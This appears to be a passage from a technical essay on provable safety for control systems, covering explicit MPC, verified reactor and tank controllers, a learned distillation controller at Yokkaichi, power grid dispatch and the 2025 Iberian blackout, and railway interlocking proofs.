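Model predictive control (MPC) is a common way to regulate a reactor or column. At each step, a computer uses a model to predict the next few steps, finds the best sequence of actions within the plant's limits and carries out only the first action. *Explicit solution of model predictive control via multiparametric quadratic programming* (Bemporad, 2000) presents an algorithm that solves all of these optimization problems in advance for plants with linear dynamics and limits. The result, called explicit MPC, is a table that divides the possible states into regions and gives a linear formula for the action in each.

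For a small example, give the water tank a variable-speed pump that can remove anything from 0 to 6 cm per step. Let e be the level minus a target of 50 cm, and let v be the amount pumped beyond 3 cm, so that v lies between −3 and 3. If the inflow is exactly 3 cm, the next error is e − v. A controller that looks one step ahead and gives equal weight to the error and the pump adjustment minimizes (e − v)² + v². The best choice is v = e/2, unless the pump cannot go that far. The table has three regions:

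- If e is below −6, v = −3.
- If e is between −6 and 6, v = e/2.
- If e is above 6, v = 3.

The real inflow varies between 2 and 4 cm, so the table alone does not prove that the tank is safe, but its simple form makes a proof easy. In the middle region, the next error is at most half the current one plus 1 cm. An error of at most 2 cm therefore stays within 2 cm, so the levels from 48 to 52 cm form an invariant set. In the outer regions, the error shrinks by at least 2 cm per step. The tank is safe from every starting level between 10 and 100 cm.

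The number of regions limits the method to small problems. Each planned action can be at its upper limit, at its lower limit or in between. With one control and a plan of ten steps, there are 3^10 = 59,049 combinations, each of which may need its own region. With two controls, there are about 3.5 billion. Most combinations are never the best choice, but the number that are is hard to predict. Jones and Zeilinger, in *Fixed Complexity Explicit Model Predictive Control*, show a problem with two state variables and one control that has 11, 39 or 315 regions, depending on one tuning weight. *Automatic Generation of Explicit Quadratic Programming Solvers* (2025) notes that such a table avoids some numerical failures because using it involves no division, but that it can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

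Engineers can shrink the problem by simplifying the model of the plant. In *Towards Fewer Control Laws via Continuous-Time Multiparametric Programming*, Lamakani and Pistikopoulos (2026) reduced a simulated distillation column from 32 state variables to two, the compositions of the top and bottom products. The standard method, planning ten steps ahead, produced 23 regions, while their method, which does not divide time into steps, produced 5. The two-variable model followed the full simulation closely, but they give no guaranteed limit on the difference and leave bounded uncertainty to future work. They computed the controller offline but have not yet proved that it keeps a real column within its limits.

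Researchers have proved some tanks and reactors safe. *HyPLC* (2019) describes a tool that translates PLC code into a mathematical model, to which the researchers add the plant's equations. They used the theorem prover KeYmaera X to show that the original code for a water-treatment test plant was unsafe. They then changed the code's switching conditions to restrict the flow rates, proved that the tank levels would stay between their upper and lower limits, and translated the corrected model back into PLC code.

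A reactor can be more dangerous than a tank because heat speeds up many reactions, which then release heat faster. *Chemical Case Studies in KeYmaera X* (Bohrer, 2022) verifies a controller for a reactor in which substances A and B combine to form C and release heat. The state consists of the three concentrations and the temperature T. The controller can only switch the reaction on or off, and it must keep T at or below a maximum.

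In the most detailed version, the temperature T rises at the rate kTAB, where k is a constant and A and B are concentrations. Both concentrations fall as the reaction proceeds, so if a is the value of kAB at one check, T grows by a factor of at most e^(at) in the time t until the next. This factor is at most 1 + 2at as long as at is no more than ½. Stopping the reaction whenever T × (1 + 2at) would reach the maximum therefore keeps the temperature from exceeding it. If the checks are as far apart as this bound allows, 1 + 2at is 2, and the reaction has to stop at half the maximum temperature. With checks ten times as frequent, 1 + 2at is 1.1, and the reaction can continue up to about 91 percent of the maximum.

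The theorem holds for any starting amounts and any positive coefficients, but the model contains no disturbances. In the model, no heat enters or leaves the reactor, and the reaction stops the moment the controller switches it off. The reaction rate is also proportional to temperature, although real rates rise much faster. An engineer could correct for this by choosing k large enough that the model's rate is at least the real rate at every temperature up to the maximum. The model would then be a sound overapproximation in this respect, but the controller would stop the reaction earlier than necessary. The engineer could also add a known delay in stopping to t. Heat from outside would need another term with its own limit.

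A learned controller can start from an explicit MPC table. *Reinforcement Learning-based Control via Y-wise Affine Neural Networks (YANNs)* (2025) does this for a simulated reactor that must stay below 480 kelvin, the temperature at which a second reaction becomes significant. Further training changes the controller, so a proof about the original table would no longer apply to the retrained controller.

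### A learned controller at a chemical plant

The best-known learned controller in a working chemical plant has no such proof. It runs a distillation column that purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, at a plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, formerly owned by JSR and now by ENEOS Materials. The automation company Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed the controller using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. Yokogawa (2022) reported that the controller ran the column for 35 days in January and February 2022. Yokogawa announced the controller's formal adoption in March 2023, after almost a year of further operation.

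Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* describes a task that conventional controllers had not handled well. Operators had been adjusting two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. The AI first learned on a simulator. For six months, operators then reviewed its suggestions and manually entered the ones they accepted. By 2026 it had controlled the valves for more than four years, through seasonal temperature changes of about 40°C and daily changes in the feed. ENEOS Materials says the AI cut steam use by about 40 percent compared with manual control.

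Safeguards outside the AI protected the plant. Fixed rules limited what the AI could do, the existing alarms, interlocks and emergency shutdown systems stayed active, and operators could switch it off and return to conventional control. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff recall operators phoning during the 35-day test to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of.

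This arrangement resembles a fallback scheme, though the companies used engineering practice and experience to judge that the safeguards would act in time. The operating record is good, but it comes from the companies themselves, and Yokogawa sponsored the Control Global article. Four years without a serious failure would be consistent with a true rate of up to three failures every four years, at 95 percent confidence. If the interlocks are independent of the AI, they are the part most worth verifying, because a proof about them would still hold after engineers retrained the AI.

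### Whole plants and living cultures

Coordinating units is harder because they affect one another. A plant may feed unreacted material from its last column back into its first reactor, so a disturbance can travel around the loop. Contracts between units can allow each one to be verified separately, but only if each can handle any input its neighbours are allowed to send.

Coordination is also harder for language models. Kim and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 on simulated machines that move and handle workpieces. Its programs succeeded in 84 percent of cases that involved one basic function, but in only 25 percent of those where independent jobs shared equipment. Tu and colleagues had models write sections of larger programs from descriptions of industrial plants. When run, these sections produced the same outputs as reference programs only about half the time. In one refinery task, a control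 value had to be 500 when the flow was low and 2,500 when a sensor failed. An early version compiled without errors but used 2,500 in both cases, and a test run exposed the mistake.

In a bioreactor, living cells make a product such as a vaccine or an antibody. ARIA's 2024 call for proposals for its Safeguarded AI programme lists bioreactors among the possible applications. Some of the control tasks are ordinary regulation. A controller can keep the temperature, acidity and oxygen level within limits if the cells' demands stay within known bounds. But those bounds widen quickly because the cells multiply. If a culture doubles once a day, give or take 10 percent, then after five days the number of cells is uncertain by a factor of two. Frequent measurements can narrow the range again.

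Proving that the culture will produce enough product is much harder. The yield depends on chemistry inside the cells that the sensors may not measure, and the cells can mutate or respond to stress. Nobody has a complete list of the relevant variables, so this part of the problem is open-ended even though the vessel may be simple.

### Fouling, ageing and changes in feed

Process equipment changes as it runs. Heat exchangers collect deposits, called fouling, that reduce how much heat they can remove. Fouling is often gradual, like the wear of the tank's pump, so a proof can assume a minimum cooling capacity. Engineers can estimate the capacity from temperatures and flow rates, and clean the exchanger before its capacity falls below that minimum.

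As a catalyst ages and loses activity, operators may raise the temperature to maintain production, which brings the reactor closer to its limit. Fresh catalyst speeds the reaction up again, so if operators replace the catalyst without lowering the temperature setting, the reactor may release more heat than it has in months. A proof therefore has to cover both fresh and old catalyst, and a model fitted only to recent data could underestimate that heat.

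Changes in the feed can be just as abrupt. Yokogawa said in a 2022 announcement that conventional advanced control handles major changes in material composition or machinery poorly. A plant can limit changes in the feed by testing each delivery and rejecting any outside the range covered by the proof. This works only if the tests measure the right properties, because an unexpected impurity could speed up a reaction without affecting any property tested.

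### Attacks on controllers

Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, changed the PLC programs that drove uranium-enrichment centrifuges in Iran. It made the centrifuges run at damaging speeds while operators saw normal readings. A proof about the original program would have remained correct, but the PLCs were no longer running it. Triton, malware found in 2017 at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, targeted the safety controllers themselves. Such an attack could remove the protection that makes it acceptable to run an unverified controller such as the one in Yokkaichi.

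Preventing such attacks requires ensuring that the verified program is the one that runs. Tu and colleagues' system compares a digital fingerprint of the delivered code with that of the version that last compiled. A plant could repeat this comparison during operation, but an attacker who controls the PLC may be able to fake the result. A physical key that blocks reprogramming is harder to defeat remotely, and a mechanical relief valve has no program to change. *Detecting Ladder Logic Bombs in IEC 61131-3 PLC Programs using ESBMC-PLC+* (2026) uses formal verification to look for malicious code hidden in a PLC program and for the inputs that would trigger it. This could catch sabotage before the program is installed, but it would not detect that the program had been replaced later.

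### How typical the successes are

Researchers chose most of these cases themselves, so the successes are weak evidence of how many control tasks in an ordinary plant could be verified. Fernández and colleagues describe in detail two of the 29 functions in the design document, and do not say how many were too large for the tool. Bohrer picked a textbook reaction, and Lamakani and Pistikopoulos picked a column that other researchers had long used as a test problem. ENEOS Materials looked for a process with a clear objective and useful data. CERN and GSI also have specialists and strong reasons to pay for verification, which a small chemical company may lack.

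A better estimate would come from choosing control tasks at random from working plants and reporting every failure, including cases where nobody could write the specification or determine how large a disturbance could get. The results from tests of AI-written code include failures, but the tests mostly use small programs that someone had already separated from the plant and described in writing. On a real site, separating and describing the task comes first and may be the hardest part.

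## Power grids: protection, stability and dispatch

Running an electricity grid involves tasks on very different time scales. Protection relays disconnect faulty equipment within a fraction of a second. Generators and other devices hold frequency and voltage near their targets over seconds and minutes. Every few minutes, operators decide how much each power station should produce (dispatch). The day before, they decide which stations will be running (commitment).

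| Task | Time to act | What helps a proof | What hinders it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection relay | Fraction of a second | A few local measurements, fixed logic, no limit on disturbances needed | Settings that don't suit the grid, attackers who can change them |
| Frequency and voltage control | Seconds to minutes | Well-known physical laws | Many state variables, generators that don't behave as specified, losses that trigger further losses |
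| Dispatch | Minutes | Little changes before the next run | Large networks, false measurements, strategic bids |
| Commitment | Hours | Plenty of computing time | Forecast errors, breakdowns, strategic bids |

### Relays

A relay opens a circuit breaker when a measurement stays beyond a threshold for a set time. For example, a relay might disconnect a generator when the voltage has been above 440 kilovolts (kV) for a second. A chemical plant's interlock uses the same kind of logic. The relay has little state beyond a timer, so a model checker can prove that it trips exactly when its rule requires.

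Choosing a relay's threshold is harder. A relay protects one piece of equipment, but if a thousand generators have relays with the same threshold, one rise in voltage can disconnect them all. Whether that is dangerous depends on the whole grid, which a proof about a single relay doesn't cover.

### Frequency and stability

The large generators in a connected grid turn in step, at a speed that corresponds to 50 hertz (Hz) in Europe. When demand exceeds generation, they slow down and the frequency falls. In the simplest model, the whole grid is one large machine:

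M × (rate of change of f) = w − K × f

Here f is the deviation from 50 Hz, w is generation minus demand before any response, M is the inertia of the rotating machines, and K is how much generators and loads respond per hertz. Suppose K is 5,000 megawatts (MW) per hertz and the imbalance never exceeds 1,000 MW. Then deviations of up to 0.2 Hz form an invariant set, because at 0.2 Hz the response cancels the largest imbalance. Real turbines take seconds to respond, so the frequency can fall further before it recovers. A more realistic proof needs another state variable for the turbines, and inertia then matters too.

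This model cannot show whether some generators will fall out of step with others. That requires at least an angle and a speed for each generator, which the network equations link to the voltage at every bus, a point where lines, generators and loads meet. El-Guindy, Chen and Althoff report in *Compositional Transient Stability Analysis of Power Systems* that methods that divide the state space into a grid of points had handled at most five state variables in such studies.

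In 2014, Althoff, in *Formal and Compositional Analysis of Power Systems using Reachable Sets*, avoided this division. No algorithm can compute the exact set of reachable states for such equations in general, so the method computes a sound overapproximation:

1. For a short interval, it replaces the equations with linear ones.
2. It guesses a limit on the resulting error and treats the error as a disturbance within that limit.
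3. It computes the reachable set with this disturbance, and from that set the largest error that could occur.
4. If that error exceeds the guess, it widens the guess and repeats the calculation. Otherwise it moves on to the next interval.

The analysis time grows with the fifth power of the number of variables, so doubling the variables makes the analysis take about 32 times as long. By dividing the network into parts, Althoff analysed a standard 30-bus test grid in less time than the undivided method took for a 14-bus grid.

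El-Guindy and colleagues split the grid into individual generators. They assume a range for the voltage the network imposes on each, compute the generators' reachable sets in parallel, and check that the resulting voltages stay within the assumed ranges. This works like the contracts between the ten water tanks. For a 9-bus grid with three generators, the calculation took 51 seconds instead of 20 minutes. Later work extended the approach to more than 100 state variables, but national grids have thousands of buses.

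A simpler model allows much faster calculations. *Reachability Analysis for Power Systems with Heterogeneous Resources via Jordan Transformation* (Ajeyemi, Colot and colleagues, 2026) bounds several seconds of behaviour on a modified 39-bus grid in about 0.1 seconds. That is fast enough for a control room, but the linear model assumes that voltage magnitudes never change. The guarantee covers only this model, which the paper tests against detailed simulations. *Beyond Binary Controllability* (2026) also uses a linearised model, and calculates how far a desired state is from those the grid can reach.

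Neural networks can also help predict whether a grid's generators will stay synchronized after a fault. *Neural Network Certification Informed Power System Transient Stability Preventive Control* (2024) uses a verifier to make preventive measures robust to uncertain demand and renewable output. But a proof of how a neural network responds to such changes does not show that it has learned the grid's real stability limits.

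### Dispatch on a three-bus grid

The aim of dispatch is to meet demand as cheaply as possible without overloading any equipment. A common approximation, linear or "DC" power flow, assumes constant voltages, lines without losses, and small differences in voltage angle (the timing of the alternating voltage at each bus). The flow from bus i to bus j is then:

flow = bᵢⱼ × (θᵢ − θⱼ)

where θ is the angle and bᵢⱼ depends on the line. Suppose three lines with the same b connect three buses in a triangle:

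- Bus 1 has generator A, which costs €20 per megawatt-hour.
- Bus 2 has generator B, which costs €50 per megawatt-hour.
- Bus 3 has a town that needs 150 MW.

Each generator can produce up to 150 MW. The two lines into the town can each carry 160 MW, and the line between the generators can carry 100 MW. If A and B also stand for the generators' outputs, the equations give these flows:

- from bus 1 to the town: (2A + B)/3
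- from bus 2 to the town: (A + 2B)/3
- from bus 1 to bus 2: (A − B)/3

Two thirds of A's output takes the direct line and one third goes through bus 2, because nobody chooses the route and the path through bus 2 is twice as long. The cheapest schedule uses only A and costs €3,000 an hour. With this schedule, the lines carry 100, 50 and 50 MW, all within their limits.

Operators also follow the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to survive the loss of any one component. If the direct line from A to the town fails, all of A's output has to pass through bus 2, and the line between the generators can carry only 100 MW. A must therefore produce at most 100 MW and B at least 50 MW, which raises the cost to €4,500 an hour. This schedule also survives the loss of either other line. If one generator fails, the other can supply the whole town, provided it can increase its output fast enough.

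### The full equations

In the full alternating-current (AC) equations, flows also depend on the voltages. For a line without losses, with voltages measured as multiples of their nominal value:

flow = bᵢⱼ × Vᵢ × Vⱼ × sin(θᵢ − θⱼ)

The linear version sets both voltages to 1 and replaces the sine with the angle. The sine approximation is off by only 0.5 percent at an angle difference of 10 degrees and by nearly 5 percent at 30 degrees. Fixing the voltages is a more serious limitation, because the model then cannot represent an overvoltage.

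With the full equations, finding the cheapest schedule is NP-hard, so there is probably no polynomial-time algorithm that solves every case. Checking a schedule is much easier. Given the voltage and angle at every bus, a computer can calculate the flows with a few multiplications per line and compare them with the limits. For the N-1 rule, it recalculates the flows after the loss of each component. A grid with 10,000 components needs 10,000 of these calculations, which can run in parallel. Checking every pair of losses would take almost 50 million.

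### Checking each schedule

Someone could write a verified dispatch rule for the three-bus grid in advance: A supplies the first 100 MW of demand and B supplies the rest. This schedule satisfies the N-1 rule for any demand up to 150 MW. But the dispatch rule depends on which lines are in service, and it is the cheapest only while A costs less than B. A real grid has hundreds of changing loads, lines out for maintenance and new bids from generators, so a table of verified responses to every combination would be enormous.

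Operators therefore solve dispatch afresh every few minutes from current data, so it is natural to verify each proposed schedule rather than a policy fixed in advance. The check can use current measurements instead of covering a wide range of possible situations, and its model has to be accurate only until the next run. As with the tank's online checker, the check doesn't depend on how the schedule was produced.

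A schedule that passes the check may still cost more than necessary, since the check covers only the limits. The check also compares steady states before and after a loss. The stability studies examine whether the grid can get from one state to the other without generators falling out of step.

### Neural networks that propose schedules

Neural networks can approximate dispatch much faster than conventional solvers, so operators could use them to examine thousands of situations. Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, trained networks of 150 neurons to imitate linear dispatch. They then calculated the largest violation that any combination of loads between 60 and 100 percent of their maximum could cause. Each neuron outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise, so the network is linear once the active neurons are known. A solver searches the patterns of active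 neurons and, if it finishes, returns the exact worst case.

The worst cases were much larger than testing had suggested. On a 118-bus grid, the largest line overload in 100,000 samples was about 16 MW, but the exact worst case was 511 MW. On a 57-bus grid, the solver proved that no permitted combination of loads could overload a line. The worst cases lay at the edges of the permitted range, and Venzke and colleagues made them much smaller by training the neural network on a wider range than it would later receive.

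*Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) extended this work to the full equations and to grids of up to 793 buses. Its verifier bounds a network's output piece by piece, much like Vertovec and colleagues' method for barrier functions. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains that the verifier can process tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor. Giraud and colleagues also used a faster version of these bounds during training to penalise networks for large possible violations.

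On the 793-bus grid, this reduced the guaranteed maximum voltage violation from 53 times the nominal voltage to 0.35 times. On a 400 kV line, that is still 140 kV, which no operator could accept. The largest violation in 5,000 test cases was 0.05 times the nominal voltage, or 20 kV, so the true worst case is between 20 and 140 kV. Giraud and colleagues describe all the operating limits as verified, but for most of them they proved only a maximum violation, which may be large. They did prove that line overloads were impossible on the 57-bus grid.

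| Study | Largest grid | Model | Guarantee | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Althoff | 30 buses | Nonlinear dynamics | Contains every reachable state | Less than the undivided method took for 14 buses |
| El-Guindy and colleagues | 9 buses | Nonlinear dynamics | Contains every reachable state | 51 seconds |
| Ajeyemi and colleagues | 39 buses | Linear dynamics, constant voltages | Contains every state of the simplified model | About 0.1 seconds |
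| Venzke and colleagues | 300 buses | Linear dispatch, constant voltages | Exact worst violation of generator and line limits | About 5 minutes on average |
| Giraud and colleagues | 793 buses | Full AC dispatch | Upper limit on each type of violation | Search stopped after 5 minutes |

Operators may not need a worst-case proof if they check each schedule. Giraud and colleagues also tested networks that predict only the generators' settings. A standard power-flow calculation then supplies the voltages and flows, which a program can compare with the limits. The prediction and calculation together were 40 to 140 times faster than full optimization. If a schedule fails the check, the operator can use the conventional solver instead, so a bad prediction causes some delay but does not endanger the grid.

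The networks that predict every voltage directly were up to 60,000 times faster, but they don't guarantee that supply matches demand. On the 793-bus grid, the version trained with the penalties matched total demand to within about 1 percent, but the match at individual loads averaged only about 85 percent. A proof that voltages and flows stay within their limits would not reveal this error.

### The day before

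Commitment limits what dispatch can do later. If generator B in the three-bus example takes six hours to start and nobody scheduled it for the afternoon, no afternoon dispatch can satisfy the N-1 rule. If each of 100 power stations can be on or off in each of 24 hours, they have 2^2400 possible schedules, but solvers can find good ones without trying them all.

A proposed commitment is also easier to check than to find, but the check has to cover every level of demand, wind and sunshine that might occur the next day, a much wider range than five minutes ahead. The check also depends on assumptions about how the chosen generators will behave. Red Eléctrica's *The SO presents its report* (2025) describes the Spanish operator's calculations for 28 April 2025, in which the operator assumed, as usual, that every generator would follow the rules.

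### The Iberian blackout as a test

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) summarises the findings of a 49-member expert panel set up by ENTSO-E, the European association of grid operators. The panel called the blackout the first of its kind and attributed it to many interacting factors that made voltage rise rapidly. ENTSO-E's president told Euronews (2026) that there was "no single cause".

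Voltage depends largely on reactive power, which flows back and forth between the electric and magnetic fields of equipment without doing useful work. Lightly loaded lines produce a surplus of reactive power, which raises the voltage. Generators and devices called shunt reactors can absorb the surplus.

Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* describes the sequence of events that led to the blackout in Spain and Portugal. In the half hour before the collapse, operators damped two episodes of oscillation, partly by reducing exports, which also raised voltages. From 12:32, large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW. These plants absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, so they absorbed less just as the voltage was rising. If the ratio was 20 megavars (the unit of reactive power) per 100 MW, the cut left an extra 100 megavars on the grid. At 12:32:57 a transformer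 near Granada disconnected because of the high voltage, which cut off 355 MW of generation. Each disconnection removed more absorption and raised the voltage further. More than 2,500 MW was lost within about 78 seconds, and at 12:33:19 Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of the European grid.

**Voltage limits.** Spanish rules allowed the 400 kV network to reach 435 kV at times, compared with a limit of 420 kV in Portugal. Spanish generators only had to stay connected up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age, so some could be free to disconnect at a voltage the rules permitted. Comparing the two limits in the Spanish rules is enough to find this problem, without advanced mathematics.

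**Generator behaviour.** Several large conventional generators met their reactive power targets less than 75 percent of the time. Some plants' relays were set to trip at voltages below the required level, or without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass. According to Digital Substation, at least ten disconnections broke the applicable requirements. Red Eléctrica blames generators for both failings, though as the grid operator it has an interest in where the blame falls. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) spreads the responsibility more widely, noting that renewable plants could have controlled voltage but were not required to, and that the operator had been waiting for approval to change the rules. According to slides by the research institute EPRI (2025), Spain had long required plants to have this capability without using it.

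**Disturbance limits.** Calculations that morning had shown that the grid satisfied the N-1 rule, but Red Eléctrica says the events went far beyond what it covers. The rule covers one loss at a time, and in Spain each loss made the next more likely. In the three-bus example, suppose the failure of generator A raises the voltage enough for B's relay to disconnect B. One failure then removes both generators, so a check that keeps B running gives the wrong answer. The model has to include these disconnections in the grid's dynamics, which requires knowing the relays' actual settings.

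Operators could not see or control most rooftop solar systems, many of which disconnected as the voltage rose. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes passages of the final report showing that the panel could not determine why some generators had tripped, because their owners had no fault records. Investigators could not reconstruct every event in 11 months, so an operator could hardly have listed them all in advance.

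Other assumptions held. Red Eléctrica reports that inertia was above the recommended level, and the panel found that even much more inertia would not have kept the two countries synchronized with the rest of Europe. The automatic schemes that disconnect customers in an emergency worked as designed, but their designers had mainly planned for the falling frequency that follows a shortage of generation. Even a correct proof that the schemes met their specification would not have prevented the blackout.

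Simulations in ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) showed that a larger reserve of reactive power control could have stopped the cascade. Part of that reserve was already installed, but only about 58 percent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected at 12:32. Staff switched the reactors by hand and did not have time to connect the rest.

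The panel recommends switching the reactors automatically, a task small enough to verify. Suppose the voltage rises by at most 0.2 kV per second, each reactor lowers it by 4 kV, and connecting one takes five seconds. A controller that connects a reactor whenever the voltage reaches 415 kV keeps it at or below 416 kV until the reactors run out. Ten reactors last more than three minutes. But if disconnecting generators push the voltage up by 2 kV per second, it reaches 425 kV before the first reactor is connected. The proof therefore requires a limit on how fast the voltage can rise, and that limit depends on the generators and relays whose behaviour the operator had misjudged.

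### Dalrymple's case for provably safe grid AI

Dalrymple published *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* in June 2025, nine months before the panel's final report. The essay used the blackout to argue for AI systems with mathematical guarantees. It noted that the investigation was still under way and cited experts at Spain's grid operator, who thought the likely cause was fluctuating renewable output and problems with synchronisation. Dalrymple suggested that AI could help by managing energy storage better and keeping renewable plants from disturbing the grid's frequency.

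The panel's findings support part of this argument. The collapse was too fast for people to stop, as Dalrymple had warned such events could be, and falling renewable output contributed to it. But the main problem was voltage control, and the loss of synchronisation came after the voltage had begun to rise uncontrollably. A controller that met one of the essay's example safety requirements, "never let voltage drop below X level", could still have allowed the overvoltage that started the cascade. Adding an upper limit is easy, but the example shows how much a proof depends on someone having thought of the right danger.

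Dalrymple proposes monitoring as a safeguard against wrong models. Such monitoring might have shown, long before 28 April, that some generators were not absorbing the reactive power they were supposed to. It would have helped less with rooftop solar systems that nobody could observe, or after the cascade had begun.

Dalrymple points out that Britain's grid operator spends over £3 billion a year on balancing the system, partly because operators don't know how close they are to a blackout and so keep large reserves. With a proof based on an accurate model, they could justify smaller reserves. But reserves also protect against errors in the model, and the Spanish calculations contained several such errors. An operator would have to check relay settings and generator performance before relying on a proof to reduce reserves.

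### Strategic bidders

In many electricity markets, generators submit bids and the operator uses them to choose a schedule. Bidders may try to exploit the grid's limits. In the three-bus example, the N-1 rule requires B to supply at least 50 MW whatever it charges. If B's owner raises the bid from €50 to €500 per megawatt-hour and receives that price, the hourly cost rises from €4,500 to €27,000.

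Strategic bidding does not make the grid less secure, because the line limits do not depend on the bids. A proof that every accepted schedule respects those limits therefore holds for any bidder who delivers what the schedule requires. Guaranteeing low cost, however, would require a model of bidders' strategies or a limit on their bids. During California's electricity crisis in 2000 and 2001, traders at the energy company Enron submitted false schedules that made lines appear congested, then collected payments for relieving the congestion.

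Markets can also affect the grid physically. Power Magazine notes that schedule changes caused rapid changes in output on the Iberian grid. The panel recommended smoothing such changes, for example through stricter connection requirements. If a limit on how fast a plant may change its output were enforced, engineers could model those changes as a bounded disturbance in a proof, whatever the owner's motives.

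### Attacks

An attacker can cause several losses at once and choose the worst combination. In the three-bus example, opening the breakers on both lines into the town cuts off its supply, and no dispatch can prevent that. In December 2015, attackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian distribution companies and opened breakers remotely, leaving about 225,000 customers without power for several hours.

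In December 2025, attackers hit more than 30 wind and solar farms and a large heat and power plant in Poland, according to a report the next month by CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team. The farms kept generating, but grid operators lost communication with them. If such farms changed their output while communication was down, an operator would have less information and fewer ways to respond.

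False measurements can also defeat the check on each schedule. If an attacker makes a disconnected line appear to be in service, the program may approve a schedule that overloads the remaining lines. Operators can look for false readings by checking that the measured flows into and out of each bus balance, but an attacker who controls enough sensors can make the false readings consistent. Relays that measure current locally, and whose settings staff can change only on site, would still disconnect an overloaded line. That protects the equipment, but customers may lose power.

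## Road and rail signals

Railway signals and traffic lights both use simple logic to decide which routes may be open at the same time, but railway signalling is much easier to verify. Trains run on fixed tracks, they occupy known sections of them, and stopping all of them is safe. On many lines, equipment also brakes any train that passes a red signal. Drivers and pedestrians may ignore traffic lights, and the number arriving at a junction changes from hour to hour. Stopping everyone at the junction would prevent collisions there, but the roads leading to it would soon fill up.

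### Keeping trains apart

An interlocking is the system that controls a railway's signals and its points, the movable rails that direct a train onto one track or another. According to *Why does it fail?* (2026), the task is to verify that the interlocking shows a "proceed" signal only when it is safe to do so. Engineers divide the track into sections, and a route consists of the sections between one signal and the next.

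Suppose tracks A and B join to form track C. The interlocking reserves C for one route at a time. It gives a train on A a green signal only if C is empty and reserved for A, and the points are locked in the right position. The same rule applies to B. To prove that two trains are never in C together, assume C holds at most one train now. Another train can enter only past a green signal, and no signal into C is green while C is occupied. So C still holds at most one train after the next move, whatever order the trains arrive in. The states in which C holds at most one train form an invariant set, like the safe levels of the water tank, but the proof doesn't need the trains' exact positions or speeds.

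An interlocking has a safe action in every state because it can always keep a signal red. A train may be unable to stop in time if a signal turns red just in front of it, so interlockings keep the route reserved until the train has passed or has had time to stop. An interlocking that never showed green would also meet the safety requirement, so engineers need a separate requirement that trains eventually move.

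Cimatti, Griggio and Redondi (2024), in *Towards the verification of a generic interlocking logic*, compare an interlocking to a mutual exclusion protocol, a rule that stops two users from holding the same resource at once. They work with RFI, which manages the Italian railway network. They note that earlier attempts were limited because each proof applied to only one station, and they are investigating whether a single proof can cover the general logic for any layout. Station-by-station proofs are already practical where a tool can produce them automatically. In Britain, engineers used the SafeCap tool to verify 26 real interlockings within two years.

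### What the Paris proofs cover

RATP, the operator of the Paris Métro, turned to mathematical proof because it was concerned about the safety of SACEM, a train-control system with more than 60,000 lines of code. It built a mathematical model of the finished program and found about 20 unsafe scenarios, which engineers corrected before the system entered passenger service in 1989 (Bonvoisin, 2017, *25 years of Formal Methods at RATP*).

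Engineers proved the safety-critical software for Paris Metro line 14, a driverless line that opened in 1998, as they wrote it. They used the B method, which starts with an abstract description of what the software must do and adds detail in stages, with a proof at each stage that the new version still satisfies the previous one. The last version translates directly into a program. For line 14, more than 110,000 lines of B became 86,000 lines of the programming language Ada. The makers of the proof tool say that nobody found a bug in testing or in service after the proof was complete. CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) reports that the software was still in use when the line was extended. CLEARSY sells the tool, so it has an interest in reporting success, but more than 25 years of service is much stronger evidence than a simulation.

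The proof assumes that the specification is right and that the computer runs the program correctly. Line 14 guards against hardware faults with a coded processor, which attaches check codes to data to detect its own errors.

CLEARSY (2021) describes a more recent contract to prove the safety of a whole train-control system, Octys, which controls trains on lines 3 and 5. The aim was to rule out collisions and derailments even when equipment or power fails. CLEARSY had used the same approach on New York's Flushing line. *Métro de New York CBTC Flushing* (Sabatier and Burdy, 2013) explains that the proof for that line represents each subsystem by properties it assumes.

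A proof that a train will stop in time depends on the braking rate it assumes. Suppose a train travels at 20 metres per second, its brakes take two seconds to respond, and they then slow it by at least 1 metre per second every second. It travels 40 metres before the brakes act and at most 200 metres after that, so a system that always keeps 240 metres clear ahead of the train is provably safe. If wet leaves on the rails halve the braking rate, the train needs 440 metres and can run 200 metres past the clear track, even though the proof contains no error.

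Proofs for interlockings can also cover equipment failures. *Safety demonstration for a rail signaling application in nominal and degraded modes* describes how RATP and the manufacturer Thales used formal proof to show that signalling on the Paris network is safe, both in normal operation and when part of the system is out of order.

Track data need checking too, because a correct program can still send a train into a curve too fast if its database gives the wrong speed limit. *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (2026) checks trackside data for the European Train Control System against rules from the standard, but it doesn't prove that the control system is safe. It also mentions an earlier field demonstration in which a formal model controlled real trains directly, responding to each event in 0.03 to 0.14 seconds.

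These projects benefit from an environment that the railway largely controls. Tracks and signals rarely change without the operator's knowledge, so engineers can check a new layout before trains use it. Railways are also moving more signalling logic into software. SNCF's *Our interlocking systems are going digital* describes the first French line to use the ARGOS digital interlocking, a 20 km stretch in the northeast that switched over on 23 November 2025. Digital logic is easier to check automatically than electrical relays, but someone still has to do the proof.

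### Conflicting green lights

The basic safety requirement at a road junction is that conflicting movements never have a green light at the same time. Suppose a junction has eight vehicle movements and four pedestrian crossings, each with three possible signals. That gives 3^12, or 531,441, combinations, and a computer can check them all against a list of conflicts in about a second. A complete proof also has to cover the timers that separate one green light from the next, but the problem remains small.

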